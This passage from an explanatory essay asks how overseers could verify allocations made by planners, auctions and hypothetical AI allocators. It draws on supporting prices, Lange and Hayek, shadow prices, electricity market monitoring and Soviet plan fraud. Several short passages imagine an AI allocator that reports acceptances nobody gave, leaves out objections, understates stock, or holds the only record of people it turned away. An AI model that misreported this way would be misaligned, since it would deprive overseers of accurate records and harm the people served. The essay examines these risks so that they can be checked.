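Economists call these supporting prices. At these prices, everyone, including the imaginary seller, prefers the proposed allocation to any alternative. To see why the revenue condition is needed, suppose an allocator gives the single item to B at a price of 3 and quotes A a price of 8. B accepts because she values the item at 4, and A accepts going without it because he values it at 7, less than the price he was quoted. But the item should have gone to A, who values it more than B does. This allocation fails the revenue condition, because the seller would earn more by selling to A at 8.

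When both conditions hold, the allocation must be efficient. Adding everyone's choice conditions together shows that the total value of k minus its total price is at least the total value of k′ minus its total price. Since the total price of k is at least that of k′, the total value of k must also be at least that of k′.

Economists already knew that supporting prices prove an allocation is efficient. Proposition 1 adds the converse: if a procedure always finds an efficient allocation, whatever people's values are, its messages contain enough information to construct supporting prices.

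The proof starts from any exchange of messages that has shown k to be efficient. Each person's messages rule out some values and leave others open. For each alternative k′, the proof sets the person's price at the most they could gain by moving from k to k′ under any of the values still open, and it sets the price of k at zero. Nobody can then gain more from a move than its price, so the choice condition holds.

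Now suppose the revenue condition failed, so that the prices of some k′ added up to more than zero. Then there would be a set of values, consistent with everyone's messages, at which the combined gains from moving to k′ were positive. The outsider could not rule out this combination, because each person answers from their own values alone and nobody's messages restrict what the others' values might be. At those values k′ would be better than k, so the messages would not prove k efficient. If they do prove it, the revenue condition must hold.

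The proof assumes that everyone is honest, so the prices aren't needed to motivate anyone, and nobody has to pay them. If a committee asked enough questions to be certain it had found the best allocation of laboratory space, it would also have discovered supporting prices, even if it never wrote them down.

### What the proof costs

One price per item is not always enough to prove that an allocation is efficient. Suppose A wants to build a clinic across two adjoining plots, which are worth 10 to him together and nothing separately. B wants either plot for a playground, which is worth 7 to her, and has no use for a second. The efficient allocation gives both plots to A. But B will want a plot unless each costs at least 7, and A will not pay 14 for the pair.

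Supporting prices do exist if they can differ between people and if the price of the pair need not equal the sum of the prices of the two plots. Suppose A faced a price of 8 for the pair and zero for a single plot, and B faced a price of 7 for one plot or both. A would then choose the pair, B would be content with nothing, and no other assignment would bring in more than 8.

A full price list of this kind has one price for every bundle of items, and each extra item roughly doubles the number of bundles. Two items make three bundles, and thirty items make 1,073,741,823.

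Nisan and Segal show that no general method can shorten the list of prices. Suppose A values plot X at 3, plot Y at 2 and the pair at 10, while B values X at 8, Y at 7 and the pair at 10. However they divide the plots, the total value is 10. Because every division is equally good, the only list of prices that works for A is 3, 2 and 10, which is his entire valuation. Whatever values A has, B could have values that make every division equally good. A procedure that works in every case must therefore be able to convey any valuation A might have, which takes at least as much communication as A announcing all his values.

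Nisan and Segal wrote in 2006 that communicating more than a billion numbers was beyond any human or machine. Machines can now do it, since a billion numbers fit into a few gigabytes, but it is still hard for a firm to decide what a billion bundles are worth to it. Faster machines also do not keep up for long, because each added item doubles the number of bundles, and sixty items already make more than a billion billion.

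The list is far shorter when goods are substitutes in the strict sense that a higher price for one never makes a buyer give up another. Thirty such items need only thirty prices, and a procedure can find them quickly. Competing brands of solder might meet this condition, but a mine and the railway that serves it do not. The weaker assumption that each extra item adds less the more a person already has does not shorten the list much, since thirty items can still require about 155 million numbers in the worst case.

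Accepting a roughly efficient allocation does not necessarily reduce the communication needed either. With two people, an auctioneer can always secure at least half of the possible value by selling everything as one lot to whoever values it more. Guaranteeing any more than half can take about 138 billion bits with forty items, which Nisan and Segal calculate as 164 years of non-stop typing. But if the items are identical and people care only about how many they get, a close approximation takes very little communication.

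These are mostly worst cases, and Nisan and Segal do not conclude that real auctions of many items are useless. They want designers to say what kinds of values their auction can handle. The designers of an AI allocator should do the same before claiming that its prices prove an allocation is efficient.

### When an AI asks

Several governments have sold radio spectrum through a combinatorial clock auction, in which the auctioneer posts a price for each licence and every bidder names the bundle they would buy. If demand for a licence exceeds supply, its price rises and bidders choose again. Large auctions can take more than 100 rounds. In *Machine Learning-Powered Combinatorial Clock Auction*, Soumalias, Weissteiner and colleagues (2023) speed this up by training a model of each bidder on their choices so far. The auctioneer then uses the models to choose the prices most likely to make demand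 match supply.

If demand matches supply, the posted prices are supporting prices. Anyone who sees the prices and the bidders' requests can confirm this without understanding the model. In simulated spectrum sales with truthful bidders, the new auction captured up to about nine percentage points more of the possible value than the ordinary clock auction.

Sometimes no price per licence can match demand to supply, as with the two plots. Soumalias, Heiss and colleagues (2024), in *Prices, Bids, Values*, prove that in some auctions no series of questions about posted prices can secure more than about half of the possible value. In their design, bidders therefore answer price questions first and then state what particular bundles are worth to them. In simulations, this cut the lost value by up to a factor of ten compared with the best earlier design.

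In both designs the model chooses the questions, but the final allocation depends only on the bidders' answers. A bidder who asked for a bundle at a price of 5 has shown that it is worth at least 5 to them. Adding up such answers gives a minimum value for the whole allocation, though it may not prove that the allocation is the best possible. An overseer could learn that a division of spectrum was worth at least $2 billion and still not know whether another was worth $3 billion.

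An AI allocator that learned people's values in this way could hand out goods directly and charge nobody. Whenever the answers proved its allocation efficient, the allocator or an auditor could derive supporting prices from the record. These would be accounting prices, since nobody would have traded at them. The allocator's owners would decide whether anyone else saw them, unless a law required publication.

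One reason not to publish everything is that a personal price list can reveal a great deal about the person. In the example where every division was worth 10, A's list revealed all his values. One compromise would be to show each person only their own list, so that they could check the choice condition, and to let an auditor see all the lists and check the revenue condition. Other people would then have to trust the auditor.

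### When an AI predicts

An AI allocator might instead predict what people value without asking them. Nisan and Segal point out that if everyone's values are known for certain beforehand, finding an efficient allocation takes no communication. The allocator could still publish supporting prices by setting each person's price list equal to their predicted values. Both conditions would then hold automatically for the allocation it thought best.

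Those prices would show only that the allocation was efficient according to the model. Suppose the allocator correctly predicts that B values the item at 4 but estimates that A values it at 3, when he values it at 7. It gives the item to B and publishes a price of 3.5. That price is consistent with the model's estimates, but A would have paid more than that for the item. Outsiders would learn of the mistake immediately if he could say so, but if nobody asks him, they can't distinguish this price from a correct one.

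Research on "digital twins", language models set up to answer as a particular person would, gives some idea of how often such mistakes might occur. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions and compared its predictions with the person's answers in 19 new studies. The twins were 74.8% accurate. Accuracy here measures how close an answer is to the person's own on the question's scale, so even random answers scored 62.9%. A model given only people's demographic details scored 74.6%.

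An allocator has to choose between people, so it matters more whether the twins correctly predicted which people would give higher answers than others. The average correlation on this measure was only about 0.2, where 1 would be perfect.

Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, got better results from other twins, which they built from a long-running German household survey and tested on withheld questions from the same survey. The best accuracy was 78.8% and the best correlation 0.59. The withheld questions may have been closer to what the models had already seen, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

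Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, tested digital twins on a window and door manufacturer's real advertisements. Twins built from interviews predicted people's reactions better than demographic details did, but richer interviews did not improve the predictions further. The twins made errors when the questions were far from anything in the interview, or when they reasoned more deliberately than the person, who had reacted quickly.

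Stronger models will probably make fewer errors, but a more accurate prediction still does not confirm what A wants. A twin that matched A perfectly last year gives an outsider no evidence that A still wants the same things, and the outsider cannot tell which of a million twins has become inaccurate.

Some systems combine asking people about their preferences with predicting them. In *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment*, Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues (2025) propose that a student write one paragraph about the courses they want. A language model then answers a long series of questions on the student's behalf about which of two timetables the student would prefer. The model chose correctly more than 71% of the time, and the resulting timetables were worth 19.3% more to students than those based on their original forms. An earlier design, in which students answered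 twenty questions themselves, had achieved a gain of 14.2%. However, the students were simulated and every course had unlimited places, so the experiment tested how well the system learned preferences, not how well it rationed seats.

The model answers questions using a paragraph the student wrote. A university could check whether the model understood by asking the student at the end. The underlying method gives students roughly equal budgets of artificial money and looks for course prices at which demand approximately matches the available seats. Students who saw those prices and their own budgets could say whether they would prefer a different timetable that they could afford.

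An AI allocator could do the same on a larger scale, acting as Nisan and Segal's oracle. It would predict everyone's values, work out an allocation and prices, and then ask people to accept or reject them. If the predictions were right, everyone would accept, and the prices would prove that the allocation is efficient. Otherwise, the objections would show where the predictions were wrong. A person could object without reading a billion prices, because finding one bundle they would rather have at its listed price is enough to invalidate the proof. But the allocator would have to wait for each person's answer, because someone who has not replied may not have looked.

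### What supporting prices leave unchecked

The theorem assumes that people answer honestly, but B could get the item by claiming that it is worth 8 to her. Nisan and Segal describe a payment rule that removes this incentive to lie by charging each person the value that others lose because of them. A gets the item and pays 4, which is what B would have gained from it. If B claimed 8, she would win but pay 7 for something worth 4 to her. Using the rule can multiply the amount of communication by up to the number of people plus one. It also requires payments, so an allocator that gives out hospital beds for free cannot use it.

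Payments do nothing to stop the allocator from reporting acceptances that nobody gave or leaving out an objection. Supporting prices can convince an outsider only if participants can see the answers recorded under their names and dispute them with someone other than the allocator.

The aim could also be wrong. An allocation is efficient here if it maximizes the total amount people would pay for what they receive, which gives more weight to people with more money. Supporting prices can prove that an allocation achieves this aim, but not that the aim is right for dividing up insulin.

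People can check some aims other than efficiency in a similar way without prices. *Allocating with Priorities and Quotas* (2022) discusses auditing a priority system by publishing thresholds, such as the lowest priority level at which anyone received the item. A patient above that level who received nothing would have grounds to ask why. However, the patient could not tell from the threshold whether the priorities were fair.

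A proof of efficiency also covers only the allocations on the list. An allocator that reports 100 ventilators when there are 120 can still publish supporting prices for the 100. Every hospital could accept its share at those prices, and the revenue condition would hold. Somebody would have to count the ventilators in the warehouse to discover the other 20.

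## Planning with prices that a planner computes

Several economists have designed planned economies in which the planner announces accounting prices and lets other people decide how much to buy. The planner can get these prices badly wrong. How soon outsiders would notice depends on what people can do when they disagree with a price, which differs greatly between designs.

### Lange's trial and error

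Oskar Lange published the best-known design in 1936 and 1937. Mises had argued that state-owned machines and ore could have no prices because nobody would exchange them. Lange replied, as Cottrell and Cockshott (1993) recount in *Calculation, Complexity And Planning*, that "price" can mean either the rate at which two goods exchange in a market or, more generally, the "terms on which alternatives are offered". He thought planners needed only prices in the general sense, which a board could provide by announcing, for example, what a factory must pay for a ton of tin.

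In Lange's economy the state owns the mines and factories, but people choose their own jobs and spend their wages as they like. Ordinary markets set wages and the prices of consumer goods. The board prices everything else, in a repeating cycle:

1. The board publishes a price for every material, machine and other means of production. The first list can be arbitrary.
2. Managers treat these prices as fixed. They must choose the inputs that give the lowest average cost, and then expand output until one more unit would cost as much to make as it sells for.
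3. The heads of whole industries make the same comparison when they decide whether to build new plants.
4. The board looks for shortages and surpluses. It raises the price of anything in short supply, lowers the price of anything left over, and publishes a new list.

Suppose the board prices tin at 20 a ton. A state mine can dig 100 tons at a cost of 10 a ton, another 100 at 18, and a further 100 at 26. Its manager digs 200 tons and stops, because the next ton would cost more than 20. The factories ask for 260 tons, so they are 60 short. The board raises the price to 26. Some makers of cans now find aluminium cheaper, and requests for tin fall to 230 tons. The manager can dig the extra 30 tons without breaking the rule.

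The board did not need to know what the third seam would cost or which can makers would switch. Every factory manager who went without tin had evidence that the board's first price was wrong. The board could have hidden the shortage by rationing tin, but Lange ruled this out because prices would then no longer reflect scarcity.

Getting this evidence means that some factories have no tin for a while. Cottrell and Cockshott, who favour planning, think this is a serious weakness in Lange's scheme. In a market, scarce goods go to whoever will pay the most, but in Lange's economy nobody can outbid anybody else. A can factory without tin therefore fails to supply the cannery, which then fails to supply the shops. The disruption could spread faster than the board corrects its prices.

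### Hayek's reply

Hayek (1940) reviewed the scheme along with a similar one by the economist H. D. Dickinson. He did not say that setting prices by trial and error was logically impossible, and he thought it would be fairly reasonable if conditions hardly changed. But conditions change daily, so he asked how quickly and completely prices would adjust.

Neither author had said how long a price would stay in force. Market prices move as soon as the people concerned know that something has changed. A board has to wait for reports, verify them, resolve contradictions and notify every manager, including those who might switch to the material. Hayek compared this to an army whose soldiers could move only by special command, and only the exact distance headquarters ordered.

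The board would also have to set one price for a whole class of goods, whatever their quality or location. A manager would gain nothing by finding a slightly inferior batch that suited his purpose. Nobody would pay extra to rush supplies to a town that had run short, because the shortage could not affect the price until the board acted. Firms make ships, buildings and much machinery to order, so these goods do not fall into classes. The board would have to examine the estimates of every possible supplier and buyer for them, or else approve whatever a supplier and buyer agreed.

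Computers have weakened the objections about speed and detail, but made-to-order goods such as ships remain harder to price, because a planner may have no earlier sale of an identical ship to learn from.

Hayek's other objections concern who can challenge the board and who pays for mistakes. In a market, an engineer who knows a cheaper way to make ball bearings can start a business at her own risk and undercut the existing producers. If the board fixes the price, she cannot undercut them, and she has to convince the board that her method is cheaper before she can try it. The board would therefore be judging evidence against its own price.

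The managers would not be risking their own property, so Dickinson proposed paying them bonuses. He would have treated a loss as a sign of failure, though not every profit as a sign of success. Hayek expected this to make managers timid, since somebody else would decide afterwards whether a failed venture had been worth trying. An auditor would have to consider what a manager could have done as well as what he did. Managers would then care more about being able to justify a decision than about its outcome.

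Blame is harder to assign when a planning board sets prices. If a manager stocks up on copper and the board then cuts the price of copper, the loss might be his fault or the board's. Investment raises the same difficulty, because the manager would propose a new plant and an official would approve it. Hayek concluded that it would be "impossible to assess responsibility for mistakes".

Overseers in Lange's economy could still see from a loss that something had gone wrong, but they might not be able to tell whether the manager, the official or the price was at fault. A shop's losses can be just as hard to interpret, but the shop's owner bears them whatever the cause, and so has a reason to find out. Replacing the managers with AI systems might make Lange's rules easier to enforce, but it would not give anybody that reason.

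### Lange's computer

Lange received Hayek's article in the summer of 1940 and promised to reply that autumn, but he took a quarter of a century to do so, according to Kowalik (1987) in *Oskar Lange's Lectures on the Economic Operation of a Socialist Society*. Kowalik thinks the most obvious explanation for the delay is that Lange's views were moving towards a mixed economy with real markets.

In his reply, *The Computer and the Market* (1967), Lange argued that planners could put the equations on a computer and have the answer in less than a second. He called the market "a computing device of the preelectronic age" and listed its faults: it works slowly, it fluctuates, it may never settle, and its price changes enrich some people and impoverish others.

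Lange qualified those lines elsewhere in the essay. He accepted that some economies might be too complex for any computer, and he expected consumer goods to continue to be sold through a market. He wrote that planners could forecast what people would buy, but that the market would have to confirm the forecasts afterwards.

Cottrell and Cockshott point out that the computer needs information that the 1930s board did not. The board could try a price and see how consumers responded. A program that finishes in a second leaves no time for consumers to respond, so the planners must enter in advance how much of each good people would buy at every possible set of prices. Mises had already objected in 1949 that a planner knows only what people value now, not what they would value once the economy reached its new balance.

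The faster method also leaves less evidence for overseers. When the board tries a price of 20 for tin in the real economy, factory managers find that they can't get enough. A program can try 20 and move on to 26 a microsecond later, so the shortage occurs only in its calculations and doesn't disrupt the factories. But if the program's estimate of their needs is wrong, the managers can show this only if they remain free to buy more or less than it predicted.

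### Shop prices and labour costs

Cottrell, an economist, and Cockshott, a computer scientist, want to keep consumers' responses but do without prices for materials and machines. People would earn labour tokens for the hours they work. Each consumer good would carry a label showing the hours of labour that went into it, including the labour used to make its materials and equipment.

Suppose a coat takes 10 hours to make. If shops run short of coats at 10 tokens, a central marketing authority raises the price until demand matches supply, say at 12 tokens. The ratio of price to labour is now 1.2. People are giving up 12 hours' earnings for 10 hours' work, so the authority orders more coats. If the coats sold only at 8 tokens, the ratio would be 0.8 and the authority would order fewer. In practice it would compare each ratio with the average for all goods, because people may spend slightly more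 or less in total than planned. Once the authority has set its orders, a computer works out how much cloth, machinery and labour they require, and the planner assigns these directly.

With both figures on display, any shopper could see that people wanted more coats and, if the authority had not ordered them a year later, could ask why. The planner could choose the number of coats but could not make people pay 12 tokens for one. Incomes would also be roughly equal, so richer customers would not have more influence over what workshops made.

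The labour figure is weaker evidence, since it comes from the workshops and the planner. Suppose the planner sends the coat workshop unsuitable cloth, so that each coat takes 15 hours, but shoppers still pay 12 tokens. The ratio falls to 0.8 and the authority cuts its order, when it should send better cloth and order more coats. A shopper could not tell from the label whether the coat was unpopular or the planner had supplied the wrong cloth. Mises also objected that counting hours ignores how scarce the materials are.

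Someone outside the workshop might know how to make the coat in 10 hours. Cottrell and Cockshott would set aside an agreed share of society's labour for testing new methods and products, and would divide it between two or more agencies, so that anyone refused by one could apply to another. They also insist that planners be able to close uneconomic enterprises, so that enterprises don't expect somebody to cover their losses (a "soft budget constraint"). Under these rules, a tailor could prove the planner wrong without first persuading the people who chose the cloth, as long as the agencies were independent of those people.

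### Shadow prices

The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich found a way to derive prices from the plan itself. While working on a problem for a plywood trust, he developed the method now called linear programming, which he published in 1939. It finds the plan with the highest total value when resources are limited and each product uses them in fixed proportions. It also gives each scarce resource a shadow price, which is the amount that one more unit of the resource would add to the plan's total value.

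Suppose a planner has 100 units of flour and 150 hours of oven time. A loaf of bread takes one unit of flour and one hour, while a cake takes one unit of flour and two hours. The planner values a loaf at 3 and a cake at 5. For x loaves and y cakes, the problem is to maximise

3x + 5y

subject to x + y ≤ 100 for flour and x + 2y ≤ 150 for oven time.

If the bakery made only bread, the flour would run out at 100 loaves, worth 300. If it made only cake, the oven time would run out at 75 cakes, worth 375. The best plan is 50 of each, which uses all the flour and oven time and is worth 150 + 250 = 400.

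With one more unit of flour, the best plan would be 52 loaves and 49 cakes, worth 401. With one more hour of oven time instead, it would be 49 loaves and 51 cakes, worth 402. The shadow prices are therefore 1 for flour and 2 for oven time.

An accountant would find no errors in these figures. A loaf uses flour worth 1 and oven time worth 2, which add up to its value of 3. A cake uses flour worth 1 and oven time worth 4, which add up to its value of 5. All the flour and oven time together are worth 100 + 300 = 400, the same as the plan. So no other plan is better by the planner's values, because neither product is worth more than the resources it uses, and the resources are worth only 400 in total.

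But suppose a loaf is really worth 6 to the people who eat it. The plan of 50 loaves and 50 cakes is then worth 300 + 250 = 550, while baking only bread would yield 600. The planner's accounts would look the same as before, and an auditor who reran the program with the planner's figures would get the same plan and prices.

The correct shadow prices would be 6 for flour and 0 for oven time, because a bakery that made only bread would leave 50 oven hours unused. By the published prices, however, extra oven time is worth more than extra flour. If the planner finds one more oven hour, it will switch to 49 loaves and 51 cakes. Their real value is 294 + 255 = 549, which is slightly less than before, so the extra oven time makes people slightly worse off.

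A smaller error might do no harm. With cake worth 5, making 50 of each remains the best plan as long as a loaf is worth between 2.5 and 5. If a loaf were really worth 4, the correct shadow prices would be 3 and 1, so the published prices would be wrong even though the plan was still the best one. An overseer therefore can't conclude from a wrong price alone that the allocation is wrong.

### What would reveal the bread mistake

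In Nisan and Segal's terms, the published prices support the plan for the imaginary people in the planner's model. An overseer needs evidence from the actual people to expose the model's mistake.

If shops sell bread at the planner's price of 3, people who value a loaf at 6 will want more than the 50 available, and a queue will form. The queue shows that bread is too cheap, but it does not show whether the plan is wrong. A queue would also form if a loaf were worth 4, and the plan would then be right. If buyers can resell their loaves for 6, however, an observer who knows the recipes and the value of a cake can work out that the bakery should make more bread. The observer could not be sure that it should make only bread, because the resale price might fall as loaves became plentiful. The example leaves out this possibility by giving every loaf the same value.

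Rations produce similar evidence if people can swap them. At the planner's values, five loaves should trade for three cakes. If people get six cakes for five loaves, the planner has undervalued bread. Alternatively, shops could raise the price of bread until the queue disappeared, as Cottrell and Cockshott propose, and everybody would see the price settle at 6.

The bakers might also notice. If they can sell a loaf for 6 and pay only 3 for the flour and oven time, they will ask for more flour, and some may secretly offer up to 4 per unit for it.

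A planner could suppress much of this evidence by banning swaps, resale and private deals in flour. Anyone can photograph a queue outside a bakery, but an AI allocator that took orders through an app might hold the only record of the people it had turned away. The allocator could truthfully report that the ovens were full, all the flour was in use and the bakery had met its targets, but none of that would be evidence that a loaf was worth 3.

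### Electricity prices

Wholesale electricity markets use shadow prices. In much of the United States, grid operators get them from the dispatch programs that Pirrong described. The shadow price of one more megawatt-hour in a particular place becomes the market price there.

Suppose a city needs 150 megawatts. A distant power station offers up to 200 megawatts at $20 per megawatt-hour, but the line to the city can carry only 100. A station inside the city offers power at $50. The program takes 100 megawatts from the distant station and 50 from the local one. Any further power for the city would have to come from the local station, so the price in the city is $50, while the price at the distant station is $20. The $30 difference is the shadow price of the line, the amount that one more megawatt of capacity would save each hour. This is useful to anyone deciding where to build a new line.

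The owner of the local station could exploit the city's need for his 50 megawatts by offering them at $90, which would raise the price in the city to $90. The program would still find the cheapest way to supply the city given the offers, just as the planner found the best use of the flour given its value for bread.

Independent market monitors look for this kind of market power. A monitor can estimate the station's costs from the market price of gas. If gas costs $6 per million British thermal units and the station uses eight million of them per megawatt-hour, its fuel costs $48 per megawatt-hour. An offer of $50 is then plausible, but an offer of $90 needs explaining. Monitors also check whether the city would have enough power without a particular supplier. In PJM, a market that covers all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, the operator runs such a test and can replace a high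 offer with one that reflects the station's costs.

An overseer cannot detect every abuse from the prices alone. In 2013 a JPMorgan subsidiary agreed to pay $410 million to settle a case with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, without admitting or denying the violations. The commission's investigators had concluded that the company designed its bids to obtain inflated payments from the California and Midwest operators. Many of these payments were made on top of the market price, so an overseer had to examine the bids and payments to find the problem.

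Much of this checking depends on binding offers and a market price for gas. An owner who offers power at $50 may have to deliver it at that price, and he loses money if producing it costs him more. The monitor takes the gas price from other people's trades. If a single AI allocator controlled all the power stations and assigned their gas, it could still compute a price for the city, and engineers could still measure fuel use, power flows and blackouts. But the allocator would supply its own cost figures, and a monitor would have no market price for gas to compare them with.

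Most households already take no part in the bidding because they pay rates that do not change from hour to hour. When power runs out, regulators may therefore have to decide what it is worth. During a winter storm in February 2021, the Texas regulator ordered that the wholesale price reflect the shortage, which put it at the legal maximum of $9,000 per megawatt-hour. The market's independent monitor later found that the grid operator had kept the price there for about 32 hours after ending the blackouts it had ordered. The monitor had enough information to identify what it considered a mistake and recommended correcting the prices, but the regulator refused and the monitor had no power to overrule it.

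### An AI that adjusts market prices

In *Max*, the law professor Edward Parson (2020) imagines an AI that would adjust the prices of a whole economy. The AI has unlimited computing power but not unlimited data. It controls production, while people still decide what to consume. Parson compares three versions of this AI.

"Quantity Max" would send each firm its materials and an output quota. Parson rejects this version even though its calculations would be perfect, because human managers could still cut quality, skim off materials or mistreat workers wherever Max could not monitor them. "Price Max" would set every price, including wages and the prices of consumer goods, which Lange had left to the market. Managers could keep some of the profit, which would give them a reason to run their firms well. But Max would need all the information about resources, technology and tastes that a market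 reveals. Parson thinks sensors, company records and purchase data may now provide enough, though he concedes this is contestable, especially for skills people cannot put into words.

He finds "Pigovian Max" the most promising version. It is named after the economist A. C. Pigou, who proposed taxing activities that harm third parties. Buyers and sellers would agree a price, and Max would then add a tax or subsidy. If a mine that poisons a river agrees to sell tin at $50,000 a ton, and Max estimates the damage at $5,000 a ton, the buyer pays $55,000 a ton. Max would also subsidise things that benefit other people, such as education, and adjust prices to remove the extra profits that firms make from market power.

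Because the buyer sees both figures, an overseer could keep using the $50,000 as a market price and dispute the $5,000 separately. But trading wouldn't reveal an error in Max's estimate of the damage. If the true figure were $20,000, tin would still sell at $55,000 and no queue would form. To check the estimate, an overseer would have to take samples from the river and talk to the people downstream. Under another option Parson mentions, a political process would set a limit on pollution and Max would work out the taxes needed to stay within it. That would be easier to check, because anybody with the right instruments could measure whether the river met the limit.

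The $50,000 might also become less informative. Parson warns that people who knew that Max would adjust the first price could manipulate it or put less effort into finding good deals. Max might then have to check some market prices against its own estimates, which would require much of the data that Price Max needs. Overseers who judged Max by those market prices would be relying on figures that Max had already influenced.

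Peter Boettke and Marian Tupy criticised Max in a July 2025 Wall Street Journal article that Human Progress, the website Tupy edits, republished. They also criticised Spyridon Samothrakis's proposal for a network of data hubs and learning algorithms, and Leo Schlichter's proposal for an AI that would reduce output to respect ecological limits. They argue that prices form when people bid for scarce things, so a computer cannot simply collect them as existing facts. In their view, a simulated market cannot replace this bidding because nobody in it loses anything by making a mistake. They also repeat Boettke and Candela's 2023 argument about discovery.

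This is a serious objection to Price Max, which would have to work out what people would have bid. It is weaker against Pigovian Max, which keeps property, bargaining and profit. Tupy and Boettke accurately describe Pigovian Max as a layer of taxes and subsidies on top of markets, but most of their argument treats it as a replacement for markets. Petrol and tobacco still have market prices even though governments tax them.

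Their warnings about politics and behaviour apply to every version of Max. Politicians could influence the prices that go into the algorithm. Firms that feared confiscation or could not understand the rules might invest less, and consumers might hoard or barter, so the data would no longer reflect what people wanted. Tupy and Boettke say their research on formerly socialist countries found that meaningful prices returned only after private exchange and budget discipline did. Those countries had suppressed markets much more thoroughly than a $5,000 tax on a ton of tin would. But Max could charge a different amount on each transaction, unlike a petrol tax, which has a published rate that every driver pays. A solder maker might be unable to find out whether its competitors were paying the same.

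## What planners could see in the Soviet Union, China and Chile

Nobody has built Max, but governments have run planned economies for decades, and historians have read many of their files. Planners in the Soviet Union and China often worked from false information. Sometimes a true warning reached people who could have acted on it but did nothing.

### Reporting on your own target

Soviet planners set output quotas for ministries and regions, which divided them among factories and farms. Industrial quotas were usually set in rubles at fixed prices, while quotas for food and timber were set by weight or volume. A factory director who fell one percentage point short in a month could lose a bonus worth 20 to 50% of basic salary, according to earlier research cited in Harrison's *Forging Success* (2010).

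Directors also supplied the reports that determined whether they got the bonus. False reporting was so familiar that Russians had a word for the fictional output, *pripiski*, or "add-ons".

The same system gave directors a reason to hide what they could do. Suppose a factory has a quota of 100 tractors a month and could make 120. If the director makes 120, planners may raise the quota to 120, and he will lose his bonus the next time steel arrives late. He is better off making about 100 and keeping some steel, machines and workers in reserve. Directors had to hide such reserves, because unauthorised ones were illegal and planners who found them would have put them to use. One cotton farm in Uzbekistan grew part of its crop on undeclared land, which made its yields look higher than they were.

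A report of 100% could therefore come from a factory that had made 80 tractors or from one that could have made 120. Harrison found 16 fraud cases whose files record what the manager claimed. No manager claimed less than 100% of the plan, and the median claim was 100.9%.

His evidence comes from two sets of formerly secret files. One has summaries of 59 of the 160 trials that courts held during a crackdown between October 1946 and June 1947. The other has 88 cases from 1943 to 1962 that Communist Party investigators considered proven. Where the files give the scale of the fraud, it averaged 25% of the plan in the trials and 22% in the party cases. The state lost nearly 125,000 rubles in the average trial case and nearly 1.7 million in the average party case, at a time when the average monthly wage rose from about 570 rubles to 1,000.

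These were probably unusually large frauds, since officials chose which cases to investigate or write up. Former Soviet managers and statisticians told earlier researchers that small exaggerations were routine and that large ones were too dangerous to be common. Harrison also thinks that minor frauds vastly outnumbered the recorded ones. He estimates the ratio from surveys of scientists, who admitted to lesser malpractice 17 times as often as to inventing data. Those surveys are weak evidence about Soviet factories, but the 88 cases recorded in twenty years were very likely far below the total.

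### Why customers kept quiet

A customer who has not received his goods knows that the supplier's report is false. Soviet customers could have exposed a great deal of fraud, but many helped to conceal it.

Tank factory no. 255 in Cheliabinsk reported on 31 August 1943 that it had completed its plan for the month. It did not finish until 15 September, which left it 44% short of the September plan at the end of that month. The regional party secretary, whose reputation depended on the region's results, told the director to make up the difference by 5 October. On 2 October the factory reported that it had fulfilled 100.3% of the plan. The minister then congratulated the director on winning third prize in a national competition. The workers knew they had not earned it and began to complain, and Harrison thinks this is probably how the scheme was discovered.

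The tanks did eventually arrive, but in other schemes buyer and seller agreed to record goods that would never arrive. In November 1960, officials in the Ovruch district of Ukraine gave farms receipts for 2,000 tons of potatoes that the farms had not delivered. The procurement office paid the state buying price of 340 rubles a ton, a total of 680,000 rubles. If the farms failed to deliver by spring, they would have to buy the potatoes back at the retail price of 700 rubles a ton.

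By spring the promised potatoes were gone, and the farms paid 1.4 million rubles. The farms were 720,000 rubles poorer, and people in Ukraine's industrial east went without the potatoes. Yet the farms could show they had met their plan, and the procurement office could show it had bought and sold 2,000 tons at the proper margin. An auditor who checked only the paperwork would have found a seller, a buyer, a receipt and two correct official prices.

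In 1958 a district north of Moscow was about to miss its quota for dairy products, so officials sent farm representatives to buy butter in city shops. The farms then sold this butter, only a ton and a half, to the state as their own, so it appeared twice in the statistics.

Such schemes needed many people to keep the same story. In the trial records, groups of three to five defendants are surprisingly rare compared with smaller and larger ones. Harrison infers that groups of this size were the best at avoiding detection, because they were big enough for members to cover for one another but small enough that everyone kept to the story. The inference depends on an assumption about how common groups of each size actually were, which cannot be checked against the records.

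### When losses do not matter

Official prices did not show that potatoes were missing. The state set the retail price at 700 rubles a ton and kept it there when the shops ran out. Factories also bought steel and machinery at fixed prices, and even a factory with plenty of money needed an allocation from the planners. Shortages therefore made queues longer without raising prices.

Raising the price might not have helped much, for a reason the Hungarian economist János Kornai identified. A firm has a hard budget constraint if it must cover its spending from its income or close. The constraint is soft if the firm's managers expect somebody, usually the state, to cover its losses with a subsidy, a tax cut, an easy loan or permission to charge more. Managers of such a firm have little reason to buy less steel when its price rises. They may keep ordering as much as they can get, because missing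 an output target will hurt them more than a loss. The CIA's *Enterprise-Level Computing in the Soviet Economy* (1987), which an outside contractor wrote for the agency, attributes the shortages of industrial goods to overambitious plans combined with weak budget constraints.

A soft constraint also makes losses less useful as a warning, because nobody has to respond to them even when the accounts show them. In Riazan, a farming province near Moscow, collective farms had 2.6 million rubles in the bank and debts of 350.2 million on 1 October 1960, according to figures that Harrison quotes from the historian Oleg Khlevniuk. A private lender would have stopped lending long before the debts reached 135 times the cash. The farms carried on until many could not pay their workers, who stopped turning up.

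Riazan had run up these debts trying to keep its party leader's promises. Nikita Khrushchev wanted the Soviet Union to match American meat consumption per head by 1965, and the province's leader, Aleksei Larionov, made huge commitments that other regions then copied. Farms slaughtered breeding stock and horses. Officials counted future deliveries as if they had already happened, and they counted the same meat more than once as it circulated between provinces. Larionov shot himself, and the affair became a public scandal in January 1961.

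Harrison points out that because the target was impossible, consumers would have been even worse off later if Larionov had lied less and slaughtered more animals. Punishing false reports would not have corrected the mistake in Khrushchev's plan.

### The signals that were left

Soviet citizens could see queues, and no official could make a queue disappear by changing a figure in a report. But a queue for meat might mean that farms had produced too little, that a train was late or that the official price was too low. The people in it could not buy from a competing supplier or vote for a different government.

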